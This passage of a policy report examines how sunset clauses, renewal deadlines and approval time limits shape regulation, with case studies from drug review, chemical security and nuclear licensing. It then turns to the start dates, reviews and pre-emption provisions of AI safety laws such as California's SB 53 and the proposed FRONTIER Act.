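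A lapse can also damage projects that depend on the expired law. In 2026, partly in response to the growing ability of AI systems to exploit software flaws, the Treasury set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and repair such flaws. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that industry groups told Congress the project was "fundamentally at risk" without the 2015 Act.

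### Renewal as leverage

If the chemical programme had been permanent, Paul would have needed both houses to repeal it, and only one member of the House voted against renewing it. Because it had an expiry date, he only had to prevent a quick vote for two days. An opponent in that position can ask for something in return, even something unrelated to the expiring law.

Senate leaders can overrule a single objector by taking a bill through the normal procedure, but that requires 60 votes to end debate and can take several days that they would rather use for other bills. A senator can therefore win only concessions that the majority would rather make than go through the normal procedure or let the law lapse.

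In July 2023, Senate leaders had no time to force a vote on the chemical programme before it expired. They have had more than three years since. Paul's objection explains why the programme lapsed, but the length of the lapse also suggests that leaders of both parties preferred to spend a few days of debate on other business.

Leverage can also serve good purposes. For example, critics of section 702 want warrant rules, which concern the surveillance law itself. Paul's scoring system, by contrast, would have applied to every bill in Congress. His demand over the cyber law falls in between, since CISA is one of the agencies that receive the shared data. An expiry date gives all these demands the same force, however closely they relate to the expiring law.

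Supporters often try to renew a law by attaching the renewal to a bill that has to pass. The stopgap that extended the cyber law to December passed the Senate 90 to 6, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* (2026). But disputes over the larger bill can also hold up the renewal. In July 2026 the Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill because Democrats objected to its cost and to military action against Iran. The draft AI bill would have tied the cyber law to an even more contentious question, whether Congress should override state AI laws.

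### Protection against accidental expiry

A longer term is the simplest protection. The House's two-year extension of the chemical programme would have run out in 2025, when Paul could have objected again. A longer term also lets companies plan their security budgets, as Murray notes, but it gives the legislature fewer chances to correct the law. The 2015 Act does not mention artificial intelligence, and its definitions do not clearly cover the computers that control pipelines and power stations. The short renewals did not fix these gaps either. The February one changed only the expiry date, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026) points out, so companies faced the uncertainty of frequent expiry and Congress still did not update the law.

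Staggered dates limit how much can lapse at once. On 11 December 2026, the cyber law, a second law on protecting federal networks, a fund for modernising government computers and the chemical fees were all due to expire along with most of the government's funding. Different dates would have kept a dispute over one from blocking the renewal of the others. However, each renewal would then need its own place in a crowded timetable, without a funding bill to attach it to.

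Drafters can also stagger the expiry dates of a single law's parts, but this works badly if the parts depend on each other. The chemical programme's watchlist checks, for example, supported its rules on site access and cybersecurity.

A wind-down period keeps all or part of a law in effect for a time after it expires. Texas gives an agency up to a year to finish its business after the legislature abolishes it. The nine months of surveillance allowed after section 702 lapsed are a similar arrangement. For the chemical programme, a year's wind-down could have kept existing security plans and inspections in force while stopping CISA from adding new sites. The drawback is that the legislature is under less pressure to decide, as with section 702.

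An automatic short extension keeps a law in force for, say, six months if the legislature has not voted by the expiry date. American education law has a general provision that extends many federal programmes for one more year if Congress has not acted. This protects a law from a shutdown or a crowded legislative week, but opponents lose the benefit of an expiry date that was part of the original bargain. Drafters should allow the extension only once, since a law that renews itself repeatedly is permanent in practice.

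An expedited vote guarantees that a renewal bill will reach the floor by a set day, with limited debate and a simple majority needed to pass it. The Senate already uses a similar procedure for votes on overturning new regulations. It would very probably have saved the chemical programme, and it prevents a single member from holding up a renewal without deciding the result. These procedures usually restrict or ban amendments so that opponents can't use them to stall the bill, which means a member who wanted to add a warrant rule to section 702 could only vote yes or no. A house of Congress can also set aside its own procedural rules, so the guarantee depends on its members continuing to respect it.

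These devices are easy to combine. If the Home Battery Safety Act had to expire in its eighth year, parliament could guarantee a vote in the seventh, after the review and early enough for amendments to go through the ordinary process before the Act expired. A twelve-month wind-down would keep untested batteries off sale if the Act still lapsed. Opponents would need a majority to defeat the Act.

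## Do time limits on approvals speed regulators up, and what do they cost in safety?

Time limits make regulators decide faster, at least where missing a limit threatens their budget and they have enough staff to keep up. The average American drug review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, after Congress had introduced fees and target dates. Drugs approved just before their target dates seem to have had more safety problems than others, although economists at the FDA dispute this. Some laws go further and approve an application automatically if the regulator doesn't respond in time, which is tolerable only where a mistake does little harm or is easy to undo.

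### The drug-review clock

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first send the FDA evidence that it is safe and that it works. By the late 1980s these reviews took years, and both patients' groups and drug companies complained. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees, and the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers and promises to decide nine applications in ten on time. The target for an ordinary drug was 12 months at first and fell to 10 after 1997. Drugs that may significantly improve on existing treatments get a "priority" review of six months. Since 2012 the clock for most new drugs has started only after a 60-day check that the file is complete, so in practice the FDA has 12 months from submission for an ordinary drug and eight for a priority one.

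The FDA meets its target by giving an answer, which can be no. If the evidence falls short, the agency sends the company a letter listing the gaps, and a new clock starts when the company replies. If the FDA misses the date, the drug stays off the market while the company waits. No law requires the FDA to meet the target, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems Later*, but Congress considers the agency's record when it renews the fees. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) estimates that missing its targets could have cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars. The paper adds that an application already past its date no longer counts towards the year's target, which gives reviewers less reason to hurry it.

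The fee law expires every five years, next on 30 September 2027. Fees covered 7% of the cost of the prescription-drug programme in 1993 and 75% in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). Before each renewal the FDA and the industry negotiate new performance goals, and Congress has generally accepted the terms unchanged. The health secretary must send the next agreements to Congress by 15 January 2027. In August 2026 the FDA released a proposed agreement on prescription drugs for the fiscal years 2028 to 2032, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

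Congress treats the renewal as a bill that must pass, because without the fees the FDA would lose most of the money for its drug reviewers. The expiry date therefore prompts little debate about whether the scheme should exist. It mainly reopens the terms, which the companies that pay the fees help negotiate. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics worry dependence on the fees could make the FDA's scientists less impartial. As one protection for the agency, Congress lets it collect fees only while taxpayer funding for reviews stays above a set level, adjusted for inflation.

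### Did the clock make reviews faster?

The fall from 33 months to 19 doesn't show the effect of the targets, because user fees began at the same time. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. In its *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Reports*, the FDA credits the fees for the fall.

Carpenter and colleagues found better evidence that the targets affected timing by looking at when in the review each approval came. For 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they calculated the chance in each month of the review that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved, adjusting for the number of staff. For priority drugs under the six-month target, the chance was eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, and nearly twelve times higher than in the eighth. Before 1992, approval was less likely in the sixth month than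 in either the fourth or the eighth.

Ordinary drugs followed a similar pattern. Approvals peaked in the twelfth month under the 12-month target, and the peak moved when the target changed to 10 months. Extra staff would shorten reviews generally, but they would not make approvals bunch in the target month. The targets clearly affected when the FDA made its decisions, although part of the overall time saved must be due to the money for extra staff.

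### Are drugs approved at the deadline less safe?

Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, first warned in 2008, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, that drugs approved just before a deadline might be less safe. They studied 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 of them in the last two months before its target date for a decision. About 14% of those 97 later left the market for safety reasons or had to carry a "black-box" warning, the FDA's strongest, compared with 3% of the rest.

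Drugs approved just before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a safety withdrawal that other drugs had, and 4.4 times the odds of a later black-box warning. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Both estimates were very uncertain because only 21 drugs in the sample had a severe problem. The true ratio for withdrawals could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 28.

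The painkiller Vioxx and the diabetes drug Rezulin, both later withdrawn, were approved close to the deadline, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, replied that the agency would not approve a drug that was not ready and could always refuse one whose safety was in doubt. FDA officials also told the journal that some of the study's data were wrong. Carpenter acknowledged mistakes, corrected them and added newer drugs. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the new rates as 15% of 88 drugs approved at the deadline and 5% of 226 others.

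After the correction, a drug approved at the deadline was still three times as likely as other drugs to have a severe problem, down from nearly five times in the first version. The 88 deadline drugs had about 13 severe problems, and at the other drugs' rate they would have had four or five. The dispute is therefore about eight or nine medicines over 13 years, though a popular medicine can harm many people before anyone withdraws it.

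The 2012 study examined the same question in 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, controlling for the disease, the type of review, how many drugs already treated the disease and how many approvals the company had won before. Drugs approved near the deadline had higher odds of a black-box warning (odds ratio 3.27) and of a safety withdrawal (6.92), and they also led to more safety alerts. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm arises because officials have to cut short their work in the last weeks of a review, when they settle the wording of the label and the plan for managing risks.

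FDA economists rejected this study as well. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that it left out obvious explanations and contained several clear errors, and report that the link is neither robust nor statistically significant in a cleaned data set. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's letter in 2008. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, describes another analysis, of more than 200 drugs submitted from late 1997 and launched before 2010, in which closeness to the target date did not predict later safety problems. But only 11 of them left the market for safety reasons and 30 received new boxed warnings, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. By contrast, among 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, those approved near the deadline had about 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, defined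 more broadly to include public safety notices.

Drugs approved near a deadline could have more safety problems even if reviewers don't rush. Reviewers approve the straightforward drugs early and send the worst files back for more evidence, so the drugs left for the final weeks are the doubtful ones. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by comparing drugs approved near the deadline with drugs approved at the same point in a review before 1992, when there was no deadline. They still found a difference. The comparison helps, though drugs from the two periods may differ in other ways too.

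Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, including Nardinelli, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* and found no significant difference in how often they received black-box warnings. This may not contradict Carpenter's findings. If the clock made some approvals worse, one would expect the overall rate to rise, but it might not rise noticeably if the extra staff improved the other reviews, and a modest rise would be hard to detect with events this rare. None of these studies tests the longer clock in use since 2012, which may have relieved some of the pressure.

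### Rushing without a deadline

Officials also hurry when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected drug approvals from six countries and regions over more than three decades. An even spread would put about 8% of approvals in each month, but December had 15% of American approvals and 21% of those in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and South Korea. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month, and before Thanksgiving in the United States and the Lunar New Year in Asia.

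Legal targets can't explain this pattern, since they run from the date of each application and differ between countries. Cohen and colleagues think that officials like to finish pending work before a break. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of side effects than comparable drugs, though the American estimate is only just significant at a weak threshold and the European one is firmer. The excess was larger in years when December was especially busy.

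The researchers worked out when each American drug was due for a decision, to check whether companies were timing their weakest drugs for December. Drugs due in December were no riskier than others, but drugs approved in December were. This suggests that the extra risk came from the review rather than the drugs themselves.

Cohen and colleagues also estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the EU. This figure is much less reliable than the rest of the paper. The low estimate takes 77 drugs approved each December, with 1,200 safety reports per drug, and assumes that rushing adds 20% to that number and that 7.6% of the extra reports are deaths the drug caused. But a report shows only that somebody suspected the drug, and widely used drugs attract more reports however safe they are. The researchers say they can't tell whether faster approval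 does more harm than good overall, because they have no measure of the patients it helps.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to medicines under the 1992 fee law saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. The estimate leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with a warning added later. It also covers the fees and targets together, so it supports faster review in general but provides little evidence about the last two months before a deadline. Most of the benefits would remain if the FDA took a few more weeks over the labels of difficult drugs.

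Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies for bunched approvals. A regulator could cap the number of approvals in any month at twice the recent average, or review again in January the drugs it approved in the December rush. The second seems better, because a cap would make some patients wait for a drug the regulator had already finished checking.

### When silence means yes

Unlike a target, a deemed-approval deadline means an application is approved automatically if the regulator misses it. Under a 1938 American law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, told the company that its application was incomplete, and the 60 days restarted each time it sent more information. She was still asking for evidence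 in late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, and that October Congress ended deemed approval for new drugs.

Suppose the home battery regulator has the staff to assess 30 new models a quarter and receives 40 applications. With a target, ten applications miss it each quarter, and 40 are waiting by the end of the year. With deemed approval, nobody waits, but ten models a quarter go on sale unchecked. The regulator can avoid that only by spending 25% less time on each model or by finding fault with the paperwork. A sensible regulator would limit the damage by letting the ten safest models through unchecked, provided it can tell which those are.

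American rules on siting phone masts attach different consequences to different missed deadlines. In 2009 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave local governments 90 days to decide on adding antennas to an existing mast and 150 days to decide on a new one. If a local government misses the limit, the phone company still has to sue, and the court will presume the delay is unreasonable unless the government can justify it. In 2012 Congress ordered local governments to approve changes to existing masts that don't substantially alter the structure's size. The FCC allowed 60 days for these, after which permission counts as granted once the company gives written notice, and a local government that objects has to go to court.

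Montgomery County in Maryland and other local governments argued that this rule unconstitutionally forced them to carry out a federal policy. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2015, partly because the rule does not require local governments to do anything. The rule suits minor changes to masts because Congress has already required their approval, and the official only has to check that the change is small enough. A new mast involves a choice about where it should go, and the FCC has left the final decision in those cases to a judge.

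Under the EU AI Act, a company that wants to test certain high-risk AI systems on real people before selling them, such as a tool for ranking job applicants, must send a test plan to the national authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan is deemed approved, though a country whose own law does not recognise silent approval can still require explicit approval. Deemed approval is riskier here than for changes to phone masts, since an authority short of AI specialists might let plans through unread. The Act limits the possible harm in other ways. A test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more. People must normally give informed consent and may drop out, the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and the authority can stop the test later.

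### How regulators stop the clock

When a regulator can't finish a review in time, the standard method is still the one Frances Kelsey used when she reviewed thalidomide at the FDA. The regulator declares the application incomplete, which stops or restarts the time limit. Kelsey's requests for more information were genuine, and they kept thalidomide off general sale in the United States. But a slow regulator can use the same power to hide its delays, and the applicant often can't tell whether a request is genuine.

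The FDA may refuse to accept an incomplete file during the first 60 days, and can add three months if a company sends major new evidence late in the review. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, has a 210-day target but doesn't count the days it spends waiting for a company's answers. A regulator can also meet its deadline by rejecting the drug. Carpenter and colleagues note that a rejection just before the deadline often returns the work to the company and risks less damage to the FDA's reputation than an approval that goes wrong.

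Regulators and applicants sometimes agree to restart an approval deadline. Before the federal government can license a hydroelectric dam, the state must certify that the dam meets its water-quality rules, and a state that takes more than a year loses its right to decide. California and Oregon arranged for PacifiCorp, which owned dams on the Klamath River, to withdraw and resubmit its request every year. This continued for more than a decade while the company, the states and others negotiated over the dams' future. The Hoopa Valley Tribe, which lives downstream, challenged the arrangement, and in 2019 the D.C. Circuit held that the states had given up their right to decide. As a result, the states could not set license conditions that might have protected the river.

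Drafters can make the device harder to abuse. Under the FCC's rules on changes to masts, a local government has 30 days to declare an application incomplete and must list exactly which documents are missing. Once the company supplies them, the local government has ten days to object again and can't ask for anything new. This prevents endless requests because a mast application needs a short, predictable set of papers. Kelsey, by contrast, couldn't have listed in September 1960 the evidence she would need a year later, because she didn't yet know what it would be.

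### Eighteen months for a nuclear reactor

President Trump's order of May 2025 tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on keeping an existing one running within a year. The countdown may pause only if the applicant is at fault. The commission charges applicants by the hour for its reviews, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping those charges. If the commission misses a deadline, it loses income, but the reactor does not get a licence by default, and the commission may still refuse one.

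Reviews had often taken much longer. The operators of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in March 2008 to build and run two reactors and received their licence in February 2012. The best-known case since the order is TerraPower's application to build a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The commission accepted the application in May 2024 and planned to take 27 months to review it. Its staff finished the safety review in December 2025, after about 18 months, and the commission issued the construction permit in early 2026.

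The order can't fully explain the faster review, because it came a year into the review and Congress had already passed a law in 2024 telling the commission to work faster. TerraPower has permission only to build the reactor. It needs a separate licence to operate it, and some of the hard safety questions can wait until then. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that has long criticised the industry, accused the commission of rushing the review to fit the president's timetable. The plant isn't due to run until about 2030, so the effect on safety will take years to appear.

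The drug review deadlines came with fees to hire more reviewers, whereas the nuclear deadlines came as experienced staff were leaving, and the president dismissed one of the commissioners within weeks of the order. A regulator with less time and fewer people has to examine less, ask applicants for more, or blame them for delays so that the clock stops.

### Approvals that expire

Early approval is less dangerous if the regulator can later withdraw it. Since 2006 the EU has granted conditional marketing authorisations to medicines for serious illnesses before the evidence is complete. Each authorisation lasts one year, and the company must complete a list of further studies and apply for renewal six months before the year ends. Once the company applies, the authorisation continues until the European Commission decides, so patients don't lose the medicine if the regulator is slow, though they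 do if the company forgets to apply.

The European Medicines Agency reviewed the first ten years of the conditional authorisation scheme. Of 30 medicines, 11 had moved to a standard authorisation, after about four years on average. Another 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn the other two for commercial reasons. Companies delivered the missing evidence in many cases, but usually only after several renewals. The authorities had not revoked or suspended any of the authorisations, and the yearly expiry had never removed a medicine against its maker's wishes.

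The European Commission has since refused some renewals. Translarna, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, received a conditional authorisation in 2014, but follow-up studies did not confirm that it worked. The agency's experts recommended against renewal in 2023. Patients and the company objected, and the Commission sent the question back to the experts before refusing renewal in March 2025. The authorisation, which had to be renewed every year, had lasted more than ten years. The cancer drug Blenrep lost its authorisation in 2024 after a disappointing trial but won a new one in 2025 for use in combination with other drugs, so a useful medicine can return after a refusal.

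The American equivalent, accelerated approval, has no expiry date. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious illness on indirect evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company then runs a trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better. More than one in ten new drug approvals since then have used this route, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. The approval stands until the FDA withdraws it, so a company with a doubtful drug has little reason to hurry the trial.

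In 2022 the health department's inspector general counted 278 accelerated approvals since the scheme began. For 104 of them the company had not finished the confirming trials, and 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its planned completion date. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs, granted between 2013 and 2017, for more than five years. The FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, 22% had been withdrawn and 15% were still pending. Confirming trials had shown longer life or a better quality of life in only 43% of the 46, so the FDA had converted some approvals on more indirect evidence.

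Withdrawal can be slow even when a follow-up trial fails. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births, but a large trial reported in 2019 found that it did not help. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020. The company contested the proposal, and the FDA did not order the drug off the market until April 2023. Some pregnant women were still receiving weekly injections of it during those four years.

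In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a quicker procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals, but did not give those approvals an expiry date. It also let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. This second change probably matters more, because companies find it hard to recruit patients for a trial once those patients can get the drug from their own doctors.

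When a drug's approval expires every year, European officials can regularly refuse to renew it, without a long fight to withdraw a permanent approval. But refusing isn't much easier when patients with no other treatment want to keep the drug, as happened with Translarna. A battery regulator would find it easier because buyers could choose another battery. It could approve a new type of cell for one year, on condition that the maker finished a long-term fire test, and let the approval lapse if the results didn't come.

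## Which start dates, expiry dates and reviews do AI safety laws and bills contain?

AI safety laws in California, New York and the EU start on fixed dates and require regular reviews, and the duties they place on developers do not expire. The main federal bill in the United States, the FRONTIER Act, would ban certain state laws immediately, but its strongest check on developers would not start until an official had licensed somebody to carry it out. An earlier draft limited the ban to three years. The introduced bill sets no time limit, though one of its authors is now rewriting the clause.

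### Laws with fixed dates

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach.

| Law | Duties start | Scheduled reviews | What expires |
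|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | From January 2027, yearly state advice on whether to change who the law covers, and a yearly summary of reported incidents | No duty on developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027, with registration from November 2026 | Yearly report by a new state office | No duty on developers |
| EU AI Act | In stages from February 2025 to August 2028 | Yearly check of the banned and high-risk uses, and a full review by August 2029 and every four years after that | Only the Commission's power to amend parts of the law, which renews every five years unless Parliament or the Council objects |

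Only the legislature can move these start dates, as legislators in New York and Brussels have already done. The bill New York passed in June 2025 would have taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it, but she and the legislature agreed on amendments that delayed it to January 2027.

SB 53 started on time because the statute itself describes what developers must do, so they did not have to wait for a regulator to write rules. Some questions were still open ten months after the duties began. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advises California on such questions, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. One of the writers has since joined the state agency that receives those reports and another has joined the AI company Anthropic,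 so the report is partly an insiders' account.

Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for legislators. If they act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. SB 53 addresses this by requiring companies to disclose what they know, so that later laws can rest on better information. The state's first yearly summary of incidents is not due until January 2027, so it is too early to say how well this works.

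After a review, California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition of a frontier model, and the legislature must pass a bill to adopt it. The European Commission can add to the EU's list of high-risk uses itself, unless Parliament or the Council vetoes the change. The EU's process is quicker, but it depends on the Commission being willing to use its power.

### The FRONTIER Act's deadlines

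Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules and receive reports. Any company that has trained a frontier model would have some duties. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would have more. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would have the most.

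The under secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of rules:

1. Minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which the under secretary must then review every year.
2. Licensing rules for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that would judge whether a very large developer's precautions are adequate.
3. Criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to trigger further duties.

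The under secretary would probably miss all three deadlines. The bill requires the usual public notice and comment, which normally takes agencies far longer than 180 days, and this agency would have to hire its staff first. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without any set process, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The post could be filled sooner without confirmation, but the bill sets no date for filling it. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years for the body meant to do this work. The introduced bill authorises no such sum, and its registration fees would cover only the cost of registration.

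The bill contains no hammer provision for these rules, so the effect of a late rule depends on how each duty is worded.

| Duty | Who must comply | Start | If the under secretary is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers | Enactment | Starts anyway |
| Tell law enforcement within 24 hours of an incident that threatens life | All frontier developers | Enactment | Starts anyway |
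| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | One year after enactment | Starts anyway |
| Hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with the framework | Large developers | One year after enactment | Starts anyway |
| Register with the under secretary | Large developers | One year after enactment | Starts anyway, perhaps with no form to file |
| Report serious incidents to the under secretary within 72 hours | All frontier developers | When the reporting system opens, due within 180 days | Waits |
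| Report every three months on risks from internal use of models | Large developers | When the reporting system opens, due within 180 days | Waits |
| Hire a licensed verification organisation | Very large developers | One year after the first licence | Waits, with no limit |

A developer could write its framework without the under secretary's rules because the bill lists what the framework must cover, from risk thresholds to the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes frameworks as conforming to the under secretary's minimum requirements. But the section that requires a framework doesn't mention those requirements, and the fines of up to $1 million a day are for violating that section. A developer could therefore argue that it only has to satisfy the list in the bill. A court might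 well disagree, since the minimum requirements would otherwise have little purpose. Adding a sentence to the bill would settle the question.

The first compliance audit may not find much, because a developer has one year both to publish its framework and to hire an auditor to check that it follows the framework. If a developer publishes on the last day, the auditor could be examining a policy that is only a few weeks old.

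The registration requirement puts pressure on the office to act on time, though the drafters may not have intended this. After the first year, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee, and the under secretary must prescribe the form and set the fee. If the office has done neither, the largest AI companies would technically be breaking the law by running their existing products. They could easily afford the penalty of $10,000 a day, and courts would probably excuse a firm that had tried to file, but the companies' lawyers would still press the office to open its register on time.

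### The duties that could wait for years

Nothing like this would speed up independent verification. The compliance audit checks only whether a developer follows its framework. A verification organisation would assess whether the framework is adequate, which matters more because a company can perfectly follow a weak one. It would report at least every six months and could examine models used only inside the company.

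This duty starts one year after the under secretary "first licenses" an organisation with capacity to take on the work. In effect, the bill gives the under secretary a commencement power with no backstop date. An under secretary who opposed the scheme could stop it from starting by rejecting every applicant or never finishing the licensing rules. Even under a supportive one, it might not start if no applicant was good enough. If the under secretary missed the 180-day deadline for the rules, somebody could sue, but they would need to show an injury, and a court could not dictate who gets a licence.

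A simple backstop would not work either, because a developer can't hire a licensed organisation if none exists. But the bill already lets an unlicensed auditor with suitable experience carry out the compliance audit. Congress could require very large developers to use such an auditor for the adequacy assessment too, starting two years after enactment if nobody holds a licence by then. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many licensed organisations exist and whether they are independent of the industry, so a shortage would be visible.

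Enforcement by the states could also stall. State attorneys general could sue developers under the bill only after opting in "pursuant to the regulations" on that process. The under secretary "may" write those regulations but doesn't have to. Without them, only the federal attorney general could collect the fines, as with the TikTok ban, unless a state persuaded a court that it could opt in anyway. Agencies often never write optional rules, as the Interior Department's record shows. Replacing "may" with "shall", and adding a date, would remove most of this risk.

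### Thresholds that can only rise

The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. At least every two years, the under secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

This fits poorly with the bill's criteria. The thresholds are meant to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let a company build an equally capable model with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If better algorithms halved the computing needed each year, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today would take a quarter of that in two years. A company that had trained no larger model would then have no duties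 under the bill, however dangerous its model was.

There are reasons to allow only increases. As computing gets cheaper, companies far behind the leaders will pass 10^26 operations, and regulating all of them would waste the office's time. Inflation also pushes more firms over the revenue and spending limits. And a one-way power reassures small companies that a future administration can't extend the rules to them without a vote in Congress. But nobody can know years in advance whether the risk will call for higher or lower thresholds. The European Commission may raise or lower its own computing threshold for the most capable general-purpose models. If Congress doesn't want to give an official that power, it could let the two-yearly review recommend a decrease and guarantee a vote on it.

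### The ban on state laws, from ten years to no limit

The bill's pre-emption clause follows more than a year of attempts to override state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on such laws into a large tax and spending bill. An attempt to save the moratorium by cutting it to five years failed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

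Obernolte and Trahan published their first version in June as a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but not laws on their use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that provision would have expired three years after enactment.

The draft contained a second expiry date that attracted less attention. Roll Call reports that it would have ended the powers of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation after three years. This Commerce Department body was to license verification organisations and receive incident reports. Without renewal, states could have regulated again just as the main federal office lost its authority. Companies would have wanted to renew the ban and safety groups would have wanted to renew the office's powers,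 so a bargain covering both was likely.

The introduced bill covers less than the June draft but would last longer. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. Section 9 has no start or expiry date, so the ban would begin on enactment and last until Congress repealed it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, criticised a three-year provision in the bill at a conference on 1 December, but that limit was in the June draft.

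Because the word "new" is ambiguous, a state could argue that duties already in force, such as those in SB 53, are not new. But the clause also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, and Trahan's office named the Californian, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. California would probably have to stop enforcing the central parts of SB 53, or defend them in court.

If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, SB 53's framework and incident-reporting duties would stop that day. The federal reporting system would be due on 28 August 2027, and the first federal frameworks on 1 March 2028. In between, a developer that discovered a serious but not life-threatening incident might have no duty to tell any government, unless a contract or another law required it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside auditing, praised the bill but asked Congress not to displace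 state laws "until their federal replacements are ready". Its comment appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of mostly favourable comments on the bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

This change would close the gap and improve the incentives. Under the introduced text, companies get relief from state laws on the first day, even if the federal rules never appear. If each state duty ended only when its federal equivalent started, state law would act as a hammer, because companies that wanted a single national standard would have a reason to help the under secretary finish. State law would also remain in force if the federal scheme failed in court. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, raises that danger when it calls displacing named state laws "a bold bet".

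### Whom an expiring ban favours

A federal ban on state AI laws favours AI companies while it lasts. People who want state regulation must win a vote in Congress to end it, unless it has an expiry date, in which case the companies must win a vote to extend it.

The length of a ban also affects its value to companies. By Gersen's formula for temporary laws, if each year's benefit is worth 95% as much as the previous year's, a three-year ban gives a company 14% of the benefit of a permanent one. But AI companies may care far more about the next few years than about the 2040s, because their survival depends on early customers and models. If each year's benefit is worth only 70% as much as the previous year's, a three-year ban gives them 66% of the benefit. Fiefia made the same point from the other side when he said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

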